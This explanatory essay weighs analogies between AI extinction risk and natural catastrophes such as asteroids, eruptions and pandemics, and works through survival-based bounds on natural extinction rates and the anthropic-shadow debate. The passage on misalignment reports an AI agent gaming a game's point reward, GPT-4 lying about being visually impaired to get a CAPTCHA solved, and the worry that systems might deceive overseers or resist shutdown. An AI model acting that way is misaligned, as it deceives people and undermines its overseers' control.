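# Comparisons between AI risk and natural catastrophes: which are sound and which mislead

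## How natural catastrophes enter arguments about AI

Debates about AI risk concern the chance that AI will do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Nobody has seen this happen, so people on all sides compare it to disasters that people have witnessed or that geologists have found evidence of, such as asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and pandemics. The debate now has a large audience. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a post in which Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed the warning and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Most people have no feel for a probability like that, so familiar disasters give them a point of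 comparison.

Whether a comparison with a natural disaster is useful depends on the argument. Comparing AI to an asteroid might work well in an argument about how societies treat expert warnings, but poorly in one about how likely AI is to kill anyone.

### Hazard, vulnerability and the size of the disaster

A hazard is an event or process that can cause harm, such as an impact, an eruption or an outbreak. Vulnerability is how badly a given hazard damages a society. Disaster researchers combine the two in a rough formula, which Mani, Erwin and Johnson (2023), in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, write as

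$$\text{Hazard} \times \text{Vulnerability} \; (\times \; \text{Exposure}) = \text{Risk}$$

Exposure means the people and property in the hazard's path. Two objects that exploded over Russia show how much it matters. In 1908, an object about 40 metres across burst above Tunguska, in Siberia, and flattened more than 2,000 square kilometres of forest. A smaller object burst near Chelyabinsk in 2013, but it came in over a densely populated region, damaged more than 7,000 buildings and injured about 1,400 people, mostly with broken glass.

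The Carrington Event, a geomagnetic storm caused by a solar eruption in 1859, is the better example of vulnerability. A storm of the same strength today could shut down power grids and damage satellites, which would disrupt water supplies, food supplies and hospitals. The hazard would be the same as in 1859, but it could do more harm because far more of daily life now runs on electricity.

The formula is crude, as Mani and colleagues concede, partly because a society's ability to cope can change how severe a disaster becomes. It fits AI even less well, because hazard and vulnerability can grow together. An operator who hands a power grid over to an AI system gives the system more capacity to do damage and makes the grid more dependent on it.

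Natural risks come from processes that would exist without human activity, while anthropogenic risks come from human activity. Asteroids are an almost purely natural risk, and AI risk is entirely anthropogenic because people have to build the systems. Many hazards don't fit neatly into either category. A pandemic may start with a virus that crossed over from an animal or with one that somebody engineered. Human activity may even contribute to volcanic eruptions, because when a warming climate melts the ice on a volcano, the loss of weight can encourage magma to rise.

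Extinction means the death of all humans. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster short of that, including the collapse of civilisation. The gap between the two is easy to underestimate. In the NASA figures that Mani and colleagues adapt, an asteroid one kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe, arrives about once in 700,000 years. One ten kilometres across, big enough to cause a mass extinction of species, arrives about once in 100 million years, making it roughly 140 times rarer. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 lesser catastrophes since 1500 that each killed 1% of the world's population within a decade. That is a rate of about 2% a year, and all 11 were epidemics, wars or famines.

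People who give odds on AI often blur extinction with other catastrophes. Some use p(doom), short for the probability of doom, to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has given 10–20% for extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to a list of quotations that the campaign group ControlAI keeps. Anyone who compares Amodei's figure with the odds of an extinction-sized asteroid is comparing two different outcomes.

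### What people use the comparison for

Some writers compare AI to natural catastrophes to raise alarm. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an incoming asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and then to look at how people have responded to AI.

Others cite natural catastrophes to dismiss worries about AI. Steven Poole (2025), in *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, puts asteroid strikes, solar storms and supervolcanoes among the risks that are "much more dangerous in the real world". John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, reaches a similar conclusion from failed prophecies. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that nothing could prevent a nuclear third world war,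 and no such war came. Mueller is comparing forecasters, and their record gives some reason to distrust confident predictions of doom. But Mueller also quotes, with approval, a newspaper's view that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to, and many of the people raising the alarm about AI are asking societies to make that decision.

Forecasters who want a numerical estimate use past extinctions to calculate a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a chosen set of past events (the reference class). Freitas Groff (2023) tried several sets. One is based on the arrival of a newly capable species and includes the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and the island birds that invasive mammals drove extinct. The weighted average share of species lost is 6.69%. Another set consists of threats that people have plausibly alleged could end humanity,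 such as asteroids, supernovae and bioterrorism, and its weighted average is about 0.005%. The choice of reference class alone therefore changes the estimate more than a thousandfold. Some critics would prefer the simplest count, in which the base rate of human extinction is zero.

The best-known comparison is about priorities. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Hinton, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

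The sentence commits its signatories to rather little, since it gives no probability and does not claim that AI works like a virus or a bomb. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was bolder, describing a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued that governments should set up institutions for AI before they need them, because the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. He also argued that countries could cooperate on AI because they have managed to do so against nuclear war. A few months later, Hassabis said that countries had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and could not risk the same delay with AI.

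In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum, the computer scientist objected to a "highly questionable analogy" between AI and nuclear weapons. He wrote that AI helps people make better decisions, while nuclear weapons blow up cities. The objection is partly right. Two risks can deserve the same priority without working the same way, as pandemics and nuclear war already do, but the signatories should have given a reason for the ranking, and their sentence gives none.

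Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who until recently worried more about climate change, calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone alive. The result would be the same for an asteroid, because it depends on how many people are at stake and whether the effort really lowers the probability, not on any similarity between the hazards.

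### How an analogy works, and how to test one

In an argument from analogy, two things share some properties, one of them has a further property, and the arguer infers that the other has it too. The inference is only as good as the link between the shared properties and the further one.

Researchers often compare large volcanic eruptions with nuclear war. An eruption releases sulphur gas, which forms droplets in the upper atmosphere that reflect sunlight back into space. Nuclear war would send up soot, which blocks sunlight. In both cases less of the Sun's energy reaches the ground, which cools the surface and ruins harvests, so researchers can infer something about a nuclear winter from how crops fared after past eruptions. The comparison is sound only where it relies on this shared mechanism. Mani and colleagues note that the size of an eruption does not reliably track the amount of sulphur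 it releases, so matching eruptions to wars by explosive force would be a mistake. The comparison also provides no evidence about whether diplomats can prevent a war.

The same test works for any comparison between AI and a natural hazard. It consists of identifying the property that the comparison attributes to AI, then checking whether whatever produces that property in the hazard is also present in AI.

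Writers who compare AI to a natural catastrophe seldom say which property they think the two share. Asteroids alone have stood for several. When Elon Musk said that AI would hit people "like an asteroid", as Fortune (2023) reported, he presumably meant its force or suddenness. Edoardo Campanella (2024) used a future asteroid strike to argue that an intelligence able to marginalise humanity is plausible. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) criticises a proposed mechanism for pausing AI development as feeble, likening it to a wail from a committee room as the Chicxulub asteroid, which killed off the dinosaurs, falls to Earth. These are separate arguments, so refuting one would not refute the others.

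Ng's submission contains a comparison that partly passes the test. It quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who says that when people are asked how likely a tsunami is to hit California in the next thirty years, images of tsunamis come to mind and raise their estimates. Ng infers that people, including some AI scientists, overestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The shared property is an inflated estimate produced by vivid images. Films about murderous machines supply such images for AI, so it is fair to be wary of gut feelings on the subject. Ng also cites a finding that people give too much weight to very small probabilities, but this supports the argument only if the probability of an AI catastrophe is very small, which is the point in dispute. Kahneman's example shows that people misjudge how likely tsunamis are, but finding out how rare they are requires looking at the record of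 past tsunamis.

A comparison between AI risk and a natural catastrophe fails outright when AI risk lacks whatever gives the catastrophe the property being compared. Astronomers can agree on the chance that a particular asteroid will strike because new observations eventually outweigh their initial beliefs, as *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains. Anyone who claims that an estimate of AI extinction is equally firm has to identify observations that would outweigh initial beliefs in the same way.

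### Three sources of AI risk

An asteroid does its damage by hitting things. AI could do damage in several different ways, and a comparison that suits one of them can be useless for another. The usual summary, which Axios also gives, is that people either weaponise AI or lose control of it. This leaves out harm that doesn't involve any hostile agent.

Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm on purpose. If a terrorist group used one to help design a pathogen, the comparison with pandemics would be nearly literal, since the result would be a pandemic and much of what epidemiologists know about transmission would apply directly. But natural outbreaks are no guide to how often people would try this or how often they would succeed. Ng argues that the laboratory work would remain very difficult even with an AI system's advice. That claim is about skills and equipment, so the history of influenza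 cannot settle it.

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes an agent trained to collect as many points as possible in a computer racing game. Its developers expected it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles picking up points instead. In another case, researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to hire a human to help it get past a test that websites use to keep machines out. It got the help by claiming to be a person with impaired vision, a lie the researchers had not wanted. Neither case did any real harm. The worry is that a far more capable system with the same gap between instruction and result might deceive its overseers or resist being switched off because doing so served its aim. Comparing misaligned AI with an asteroid can convey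 how much people stand to lose, but it leaves out this possibility, because an asteroid has no aim and does not react to people trying to stop it.

An AI system can cause accidents and social disruption without anyone intending harm and without the system pursuing the wrong goal. It can break, or it can work as designed and still be disruptive, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. Comparisons with natural hazards fit these risks best. Mani and colleagues describe how a failure in one system spreads to others that rely on it. One of their cases was an accident in which the container ship Ever Given got stuck in the Suez Canal for six days, costing world trade an estimated $6–10 billion a week. An AI failure in shipping or banking could spread in the same way, because the spread depends mostly on how the systems are connected and much less on what caused the first failure.

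## The background rate: what human survival shows about natural extinction

The background rate, which is the yearly rate of human extinction from all natural causes together, is a better starting point for comparisons with AI than a simple count of past human extinctions. That count puts the base rate at zero, but it would do the same for any species that hasn't yet died out, and more than 99% of the species that ever lived have died out.

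To find the background rate, one could list the natural hazards, estimate how often each would kill everyone, and add up the results. The estimates would be shaky, and the list would almost certainly be too short. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and worked out only in 1980 that an impact could cause a mass extinction. Ord sees no particular sign that such discoveries are running out.

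Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reasoned from how long humans have survived rather than from a list of hazards. Early humans lived with natural hazards, including any that are still undiscovered, and if the combined risk had been high, they would probably have died out long ago.

### From survival to a bound

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% in each century, the chance of surviving all of them would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so a risk that high is very hard to believe. A risk of 0.001% a century would have given humans a 98% chance of lasting this long, so their survival is no evidence against it. The highest risk that is plausible given human survival lies somewhere between these two figures.

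To find out where, let μ be the yearly rate of extinction, and assume that it stays the same from year to year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − μ, and the chance of surviving *t* years in a row is (1 − μ) multiplied by itself *t* times. For small rates this is almost exactly

$$P(\text{survive } t \text{ years}) = e^{-\mu t}$$

Fossils give some support to the assumption of a constant extinction rate. Across a wide variety of organisms, species and larger groups have lasted about as long as we would expect if their risk of extinction were constant.

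The formula gives the probability of the evidence, which is survival for *t* years, under any rate one cares to try. The rate that fits best is zero, since survival would then be certain. The relative likelihood of another rate is the probability of survival under that rate divided by the probability under the best one. Because the best one gives a probability of 1, the relative likelihood *L* is simply e^(−μt). (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a rate of 1 in 100 million a year as their baseline instead of zero, but survival is 99.8% probable at that rate, so the results hardly change.) Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

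$$\mu = \frac{-\ln L}{t}$$

The last step is to choose how small *L* must be before a rate counts as too high. With *L* = 0.1 and *t* = 200,000 years, −ln *L* is 2.303, and dividing by 200,000 gives a rate of 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. At any higher rate, humans would have had less than a 10% chance of surviving that long. With *L* = one in a million, −ln *L* is 13.8 and the rate is about 1 in 14,000 a year.

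The stricter test produces the higher ceiling because ruling out a rate with near certainty takes more evidence, so only very high rates fail. Making the test 100,000 times stricter raises the ceiling only sixfold, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of *L*.

The other choice is when to start counting. Because *t* is in the denominator, doubling the survival time halves the ceiling. The figure of 200,000 years comes from fossils of anatomically modern humans found in Ethiopia, and it now looks too low. In *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, Vidal and colleagues (2022) dated an eruption that must be younger than the fossils, which gives the fossils a minimum age of 233,000 years, give or take 22,000. Using 233,000 years would tighten the two bounds to about 1 in 101,000 and 1 in 17,000. A fossil from Morocco is older, at around 315,000 years, although its skull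 may have some more primitive features. One could also count from the split between modern humans and Neanderthals, or from the beginning of the genus *Homo*, which includes both.

| Start of the count | Years survived | Yearly bound, *L* = 0.1 | Yearly bound, *L* = one in a million | Same bounds per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.12% and 0.69% |
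| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.073% and 0.44% |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.039% and 0.23% |
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 0.012% and 0.069% |

The risk per century is 1 − e^(−100μ), which for rates this low is very nearly a hundred times the yearly rate.

The last row deserves more caution than the first. A genus survives as long as any of its branches does, and several human species died out during those two million years while *Homo* carried on. Its record therefore puts an upper bound on the risk of losing every branch at once. Applying that bound to *Homo sapiens*, the only surviving branch, assumes that one species is as hard to wipe out as several. This may well be true, because today's humans are far more numerous and widespread than any of their relatives were, but the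 survival record alone doesn't establish it.

### Relative likelihood and prior beliefs

A relative likelihood of 0.1 means that the probability of surviving for 200,000 years would be 10% if the rate were 1 in 87,000. It is easy to misread this as a 10% chance that the rate is 1 in 87,000 or higher. Calculating the probability of a rate from survival requires a prior, meaning a view of how probable each rate was before taking survival into account.

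If someone thinks only two extinction rates are possible, 1 in 87,000 and practically zero, human survival multiplies their odds on the higher rate by 0.1. A person who began with even odds would then give the higher rate a probability of 9%. Ord, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, describes somebody who starts by thinking about how violent asteroid impacts are and finds extinction very plausible. If that person began 90% sure of the higher rate, their odds would fall from 9 to 1 to 0.9 to 1, which is still a probability of 47%.

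The stricter bound depends much less on people's initial beliefs. With a rate of 1 in 14,000 instead of 1 in 87,000, the person who was 90% sure of the higher rate ends up giving it a probability of about nine in a million. This is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can speak of "modest confidence" in the first bound and "near certainty" in the second. Both phrases assume that the reader did not start out almost convinced of a high rate, but it would take an extreme prior to make a rate above 1 in 14,000 plausible.

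Most people think a range of rates is possible. If every rate was equally probable beforehand, the probability that the true rate is above some value μ, given survival for t years, is exactly e^(−μt). In that case the misreading gives the right answer, and there is a 10% chance that the rate is above 1 in 87,000. But this is a strange prior, because it makes a rate between 1 and 2 in 1,000 ten times as probable as all rates below 1 in 10,000 combined. Someone unsure even of the order of magnitude might instead give equal probability to each tenfold step between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. With the same evidence, the chance of a rate above 1 in 87,000 is then about 0.6%, lower by a factor of more than fifteen.

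The choice of threshold also explains why different figures circulate for the same result. In the interview, Ord says that 2,000 centuries of survival imply a risk of less than about 1 in 2,000 per century. *Summary of The Precipice*, a digest of Ord's book on existential risk, gives the same number as a best guess (below 0.05% a century) and adds that one can be extremely confident the risk is below 0.34%. The 0.05% figure is one divided by the number of centuries survived, which is also the average rate expected after starting from the flat prior. The 0.34% figure corresponds to a relative likelihood of roughly one in a thousand. Both are consistent with the table, since all these figures come from the same record under different standards of proof.

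### Checking the bound against other evidence

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their bound with four other kinds of evidence. Any of these could have cast doubt on the bound, although none measures the human extinction rate. If mammal species typically lasted only 10,000 years, for example, humanity's long survival would look like a fluke. These records are also less exposed than the human one to a possible observation selection effect, since people can only observe a history in which their own ancestors survived, however unlikely that was.

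Biologists measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years. A million species-years could be one species lasting a million years or a thousand species lasting a thousand years each. The highest median estimate for mammals that the authors cite is 1.8, which means a single species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. Another estimate from fossils, for mammals since the end of the dinosaurs, is 0.4. Methods that use genetic family trees give only 0.023 for mammals and between 0.219 and 0.359 for primates, though other researchers have criticised these methods. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) argues from several lines of evidence that even the usual benchmark of 1 is substantially too high.

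All these rates are well below the bounds based on 200,000 years, but the highest is above the tightest bound, the 1 in 870,000 for the genus *Homo*. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they have a huge population, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. But they also have large bodies and long generations, which sometimes go with a higher risk of extinction.

The closest relatives of modern humans are a smaller but arguably more relevant sample. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. These spans are in line with the one to two million years that *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives for a typical mammal species. Among hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), the median species covers about 620,000 years of the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps.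 If the extinction rate μ is constant, half of all species die out within ln(2)/μ years, so these medians correspond to rates of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million a year.

Those rates are consistent with the bound, but they probably overstate how often natural catastrophes cause extinction. A species can disappear from the fossil record because it gradually evolved into another one, without any catastrophe. *Homo sapiens* also probably drove some of the other human species extinct, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call an early form of anthropogenic extinction risk.

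The third check uses how often the hazards occur. A hazard can't cause extinction more often than it occurs, so the frequency of large impacts, for example, is an upper limit on how often they could cause human extinction. The table shows the average intervals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, next to later figures from *Extinction of the human species*, a review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025).

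| Event | Average interval, 2019 paper | Average interval, 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | – |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | – |
| Eruption of at least 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 or 1.1 million years, depending on the study | 60,000 to 6 million years, for the very largest |
| Flood basalt (lava flows lasting hundreds of thousands of years) | 32 million years | 20 to 30 million years |
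| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 250 to 500 million years, for all stellar explosions |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | included above |
| Vacuum collapse | more than 1 billion years | – |

A gamma-ray burst is a narrow beam of radiation from certain exploding stars or from colliding neutron stars. Its main danger, like that of a supernova, is damage to the ozone layer. Some theories of physics also allow vacuum collapse, in which empty space would drop to a lower energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached.

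Only one entry, for volcanic eruptions, seems to conflict with the bounds. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that eruptions every 17,000 years would exceed their most conservative bound, but that bound is 1 in 14,000, so the eruptions are slightly too rare to exceed it. They would be about five times as frequent as the 1 in 87,000 bound allows if every one of them killed everybody. They clearly don't, because people survived the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past two million years. Ord accepts a chance of about 1 in 200 that an eruption of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres will happen this century, but puts the risk of such an eruption causing an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, at about 1 in 10,000.

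If we exclude these eruptions and the smaller asteroids, and assume that every other hazard in the 2019 column would kill everyone, the rates add up to about 1 in 4.7 million a year, less than a fifth of the tightest survival bound. This is reassuring about the hazards in the table, but the sum leaves out disease and any hazard nobody has thought of, omissions that the survival method was meant to avoid.

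The fourth check, mass extinctions, covers some of those unknown causes. Palaeontologists count five major ones in the past 541 million years, fewer than one every 100 million years. Including 13 smaller ones raises the frequency to about one every 30 million years, which is still about 2,000 times lower than the 1 in 14,000 bound. *Summary of The Precipice* suggests that, because humans now live in so many environments, perhaps only a mass extinction could wipe them out. On that assumption, the five major events imply a risk of about one in a million per century.

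This last step gives too optimistic an estimate of total natural risk. A mass extinction shows up in the rocks because many unrelated species vanish at around the same time. A disease that killed only one kind of ape would leave no such trace. The fossil record of other species is good evidence about impacts and eruptions, which damage the climate for everything alive. It suggests that the true rate of extinction from these causes is well below the upper bound that human survival alone can establish.

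### The risks that the bound covers

The derivation assumed a constant rate, but it doesn't need one. If the rate varies over time, the chance of survival depends on its average. Writing μ(s) for the rate at time *s*, the average over *t* years is

$$\Theta(t) = \frac{1}{t}\int_0^t \mu(s)\,ds$$

and the chance of surviving is e^(−Θ(t)t). The same algebra as before then puts the same ceiling on Θ. So the bound holds for the average past rate whatever the ups and downs along the way.

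However, a low average risk over human history does not rule out a high risk today. A risk that was zero for 199,900 years and then 1% a year for the last hundred would average 1 in 200,000 a year, well within even the 1 in 87,000 bound. Humans would have had a 37% chance of surviving that century, so their survival is hardly any evidence against such a risk. If the rate stayed the same, they would face a 63% chance of extinction over the next century.

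We can therefore infer the present risk from the past average only if we assume that the risk has stayed constant or fallen. This is easy to accept for the arrival of asteroids, since the Solar System has changed little in 200,000 years. Ord thinks that human vulnerability has, if anything, fallen. *Homo sapiens* lived only in Africa for around 130,000 of those years, so a disaster on that one continent might have reached everyone. People now live on many continents and grow many kinds of crops. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a dissenting view from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that the ancient record leaves out the fragility of modern civilisation.

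For some hazards, astronomers can now set a lower limit on the risk than 200,000 years of human survival could justify. Ord puts the risk of being hit by an asteroid ten kilometres across at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, but at most a hundredth of that in the next one. TheLATTER figure is lower because astronomers believe they have found all the asteroids of that size near the Earth and none is on course to hit it.

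The length of the human record puts no upper limit on risks that people have only recently created, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, because earlier humans never had to survive them. It doesn't show that these risks are high either, but it does give a figure to compare them with. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make this comparison for nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction through a nuclear winter, then even the lower of Kennedy's odds implies a risk of extinction that year of about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the most conservative upper bound on the natural risk and more than 250 times the tightest.

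The arithmetic is right, but both inputs are guesses. Kennedy was judging a single crisis, and the figure of one in a thousand is an assumption. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave people much less able to deal with other threats. Still, the calculation makes it plausible that human-made risks are greater than natural ones, because natural risk is so low that a human-made risk needn't be very high to exceed it.

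The natural record can put an upper limit on a human-made risk only if the same dangerous event also happens in nature. Particle accelerators are a good example. Physicists have asked whether one might set off a catastrophe such as vacuum collapse. Cosmic rays produce equivalent collisions all the time, so if such collisions destroyed planets, planets would already be disappearing. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, first argue that natural catastrophes of this sort happen less than once in a billion years, then derive an upper limit of one in a trillion per year for accelerators. The inference works only as long as the natural collisions are more frequent than the artificial ones.

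### A natural disease in a connected world

Some risks are natural in origin but depend heavily on how people live. A small asteroid impact might do little damage by itself but lead to disaster if a government mistook it for a nuclear attack. Infectious disease is a more important case, because an outbreak that would once have killed off an isolated group can now spread around the world by plane.

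For natural risks that human activity may have increased, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ask how large the increase would have to be for a given claim to be true. Suppose someone claims that a natural disease now has a chance of more than 1 in 1,000 of causing human extinction in any given year, which is nearly 10% a century. The most conservative bound on the background rate is about 1 in 14,000 a year, so modern conditions would have to have raised the risk by a factor of more than 14. Under the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000, the factor is 870. Since the bound covers all natural causes and disease is only one, the real factor would have to be larger still.

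By the same reasoning, if a risk is more than twice the bound on natural risk, most of it must come from human activity. It then makes more sense to study the places where that activity happens, such as airports, farms and cities, than to study the distant past.

For contagion, a factor of 14 may not be a large increase. For most of human history, no infected person could cross certain oceans, so the chance of one outbreak reaching everybody was tiny. Now that travellers can cross those oceans in a day, that chance could easily have grown by a factor of 14, or even 870. More modest claims about the risk require a smaller increase. A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is compatible with 200,000 years of survival even if modern travel hasn't raised it, and under the tightest bound it would need to have risen only about ninefold. The calculation is therefore a good reason to doubt extreme claims about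 natural disease, but not to dismiss moderate ones.

Other evidence also suggests that the risk is low. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. They know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Such a pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them.

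Travel may not always raise the risk. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes a University of Oxford model in which frequent contact between populations spreads milder infections, leaving people partly immune to deadlier strains that appear later. For diseases that behave like this, the factor could be less than one. This effect would offer little protection against a pathogen unlike anything already in circulation, because people would not have gained immunity from a milder relative.

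## The anthropic shadow: whether survival hides past danger

The upper bound on natural extinction risk comes from a record that only survivors could have compiled. If an eruption had killed every human 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to count eruptions, so the past may look safer than it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this concern into an argument about how to estimate risks. Their title has become the usual name for past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks.

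The dispute applies to human-made risks as well as volcanoes. Some people argue that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about how dangerous it was, because nobody would be around to discuss a war that had killed everyone. If that is right, surviving AI so far is no evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### How survivors could undercount disasters

Researchers often estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, huge eruptions and exploding stars from how often these events have happened. Ćirković and colleagues claim that this method systematically underestimates the risk of any event that destroys its potential observers.

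*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already presented the model behind the claim. In it, P is the chance that a huge eruption happens during a given stretch of the past, say a million years, and Q is the chance that humans survive such an eruption. Ćirković tries P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1.

Now imagine 1,000 planets like that. About 500 have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 500 have one, and only 50 of those still have inhabitants afterwards. So there are 550 planets where anyone is left to study geology, and 50 of them, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. In general the share is

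$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

The top of the fraction is the chance that an eruption happens and people survive it. The bottom is the chance that people survive, with or without an eruption. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors expect to see.

The discrepancy grows as eruptions get deadlier or rarer. Dividing P by the fraction above gives (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which is 50.5 if Q falls to 0.01 and P stays at 0.5, and 9.9 if Q stays at 0.1 and P falls to 0.01. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, because no survivor can find a past eruption that killed everyone. Ćirković and colleagues conclude, in a passage Thomas quotes, that for events certain to wipe out humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

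Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but it uses a known P to work out what survivors will probably see. A geologist wants to estimate P from what survivors have seen, and the calculation might not work in reverse.

### Planets that formed late

Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that even if cosmic catastrophes were very frequent, people should still expect to find themselves on a planet that had escaped so far. To get around this problem, they used the date when the Earth formed instead of the length of time it has survived.

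They were concerned with events such as vacuum collapse, which would stop new planets from forming in the region of space it destroyed. Suppose these events happen at random, once in τ years on average. Before a planet can have observers, its region has to stay safe until the planet forms, *t*<sub>f</sub> years after the Big Bang, and then for however long evolution takes, *t*<sub>o</sub>. The chance of that is

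$$e^{-(t_f+t_o)/\tau} = e^{-t_f/\tau}\times e^{-t_o/\tau}$$

If evolution takes about as long on late planets as on early ones, the last factor is the same for both, so we can compare them without knowing how long evolution usually takes, which nobody knows. The remaining factor favours early planets, and strongly so when τ is short. If catastrophes came every 100 million years on average, a planet that formed a billion years after another would be about 22,000 times less likely to end up with observers. Almost all civilisations would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so it would be a very unusual place to find one.

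Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with a model of when planets form and ruled out, with 95% confidence, an average interval between sterilising events shorter than 2.5 billion years. At 99.9% confidence the limit is one billion years, which is the figure they used in their argument about particle accelerators.

Their method does not help with asteroids or volcanoes. These threaten a planet only once it exists, so a planet that formed late faced no extra danger before forming, and its formation date is not evidence about these risks.

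### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had a similar worry about their own bound. A species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science, a step they call observerhood. If so, any species able to study its past will already have survived for a long time, however dangerous its world is. They tried four models of this step, each time asking how probable humanity's survival record would be given that humans had become observers.

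In the simplest model, observerhood arrives by chance in a single step, with the same probability every year. A lucky mutation that produced language would be an example. If the step usually comes quickly, the original bound hardly changes. If it is extremely improbable in any given year, the relative likelihood of an extinction rate μ after *t* years rises from e^(−μt) towards

$$L = (1+\mu t)\,e^{-\mu t}$$

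With *L* = 0.1, the required μt rises from 2.30 to 3.89. Over 200,000 years, that weakens the bound from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 51,000. The stricter bound weakens from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. Both changes are smaller than a factor of two, and they can't get any bigger in this model, however slow the step is.

A dangerous world produces observers early or not at all. Suppose species last 1,000 years on average but need an average of a million years to become observers. Nearly every species dies out first. The few that succeed do so unusually fast, typically within about 1,000 years, so they look back on a short history. A species that looks back on 200,000 years probably doesn't live in such a dangerous world.

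This reasoning fails if observers cannot arise quickly. In the most extreme model, observerhood always takes exactly *s* years, and the relative likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−s)), so only the years after *s* count as evidence. If *s* were 190,000, a record of 200,000 years would contain just 10,000 useful ones, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 would weaken to about 1 in 4,300. If *s* were 200,000, there would be no bound at all. Models with many steps can come close to this extreme. With two steps, survivors in a very dangerous world still see only about 2,000 years of history, but with 16 steps, a record of around 200,000 years would be unsurprising even at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000.

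Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible. If humans faced extinction once every 10,000 years on average, their chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who allows for a fluke that unlikely should also allow for people developing science within 10,000 years, which seems less far-fetched. With 16 steps, the chance of developing science that quickly would be under one in a trillion.

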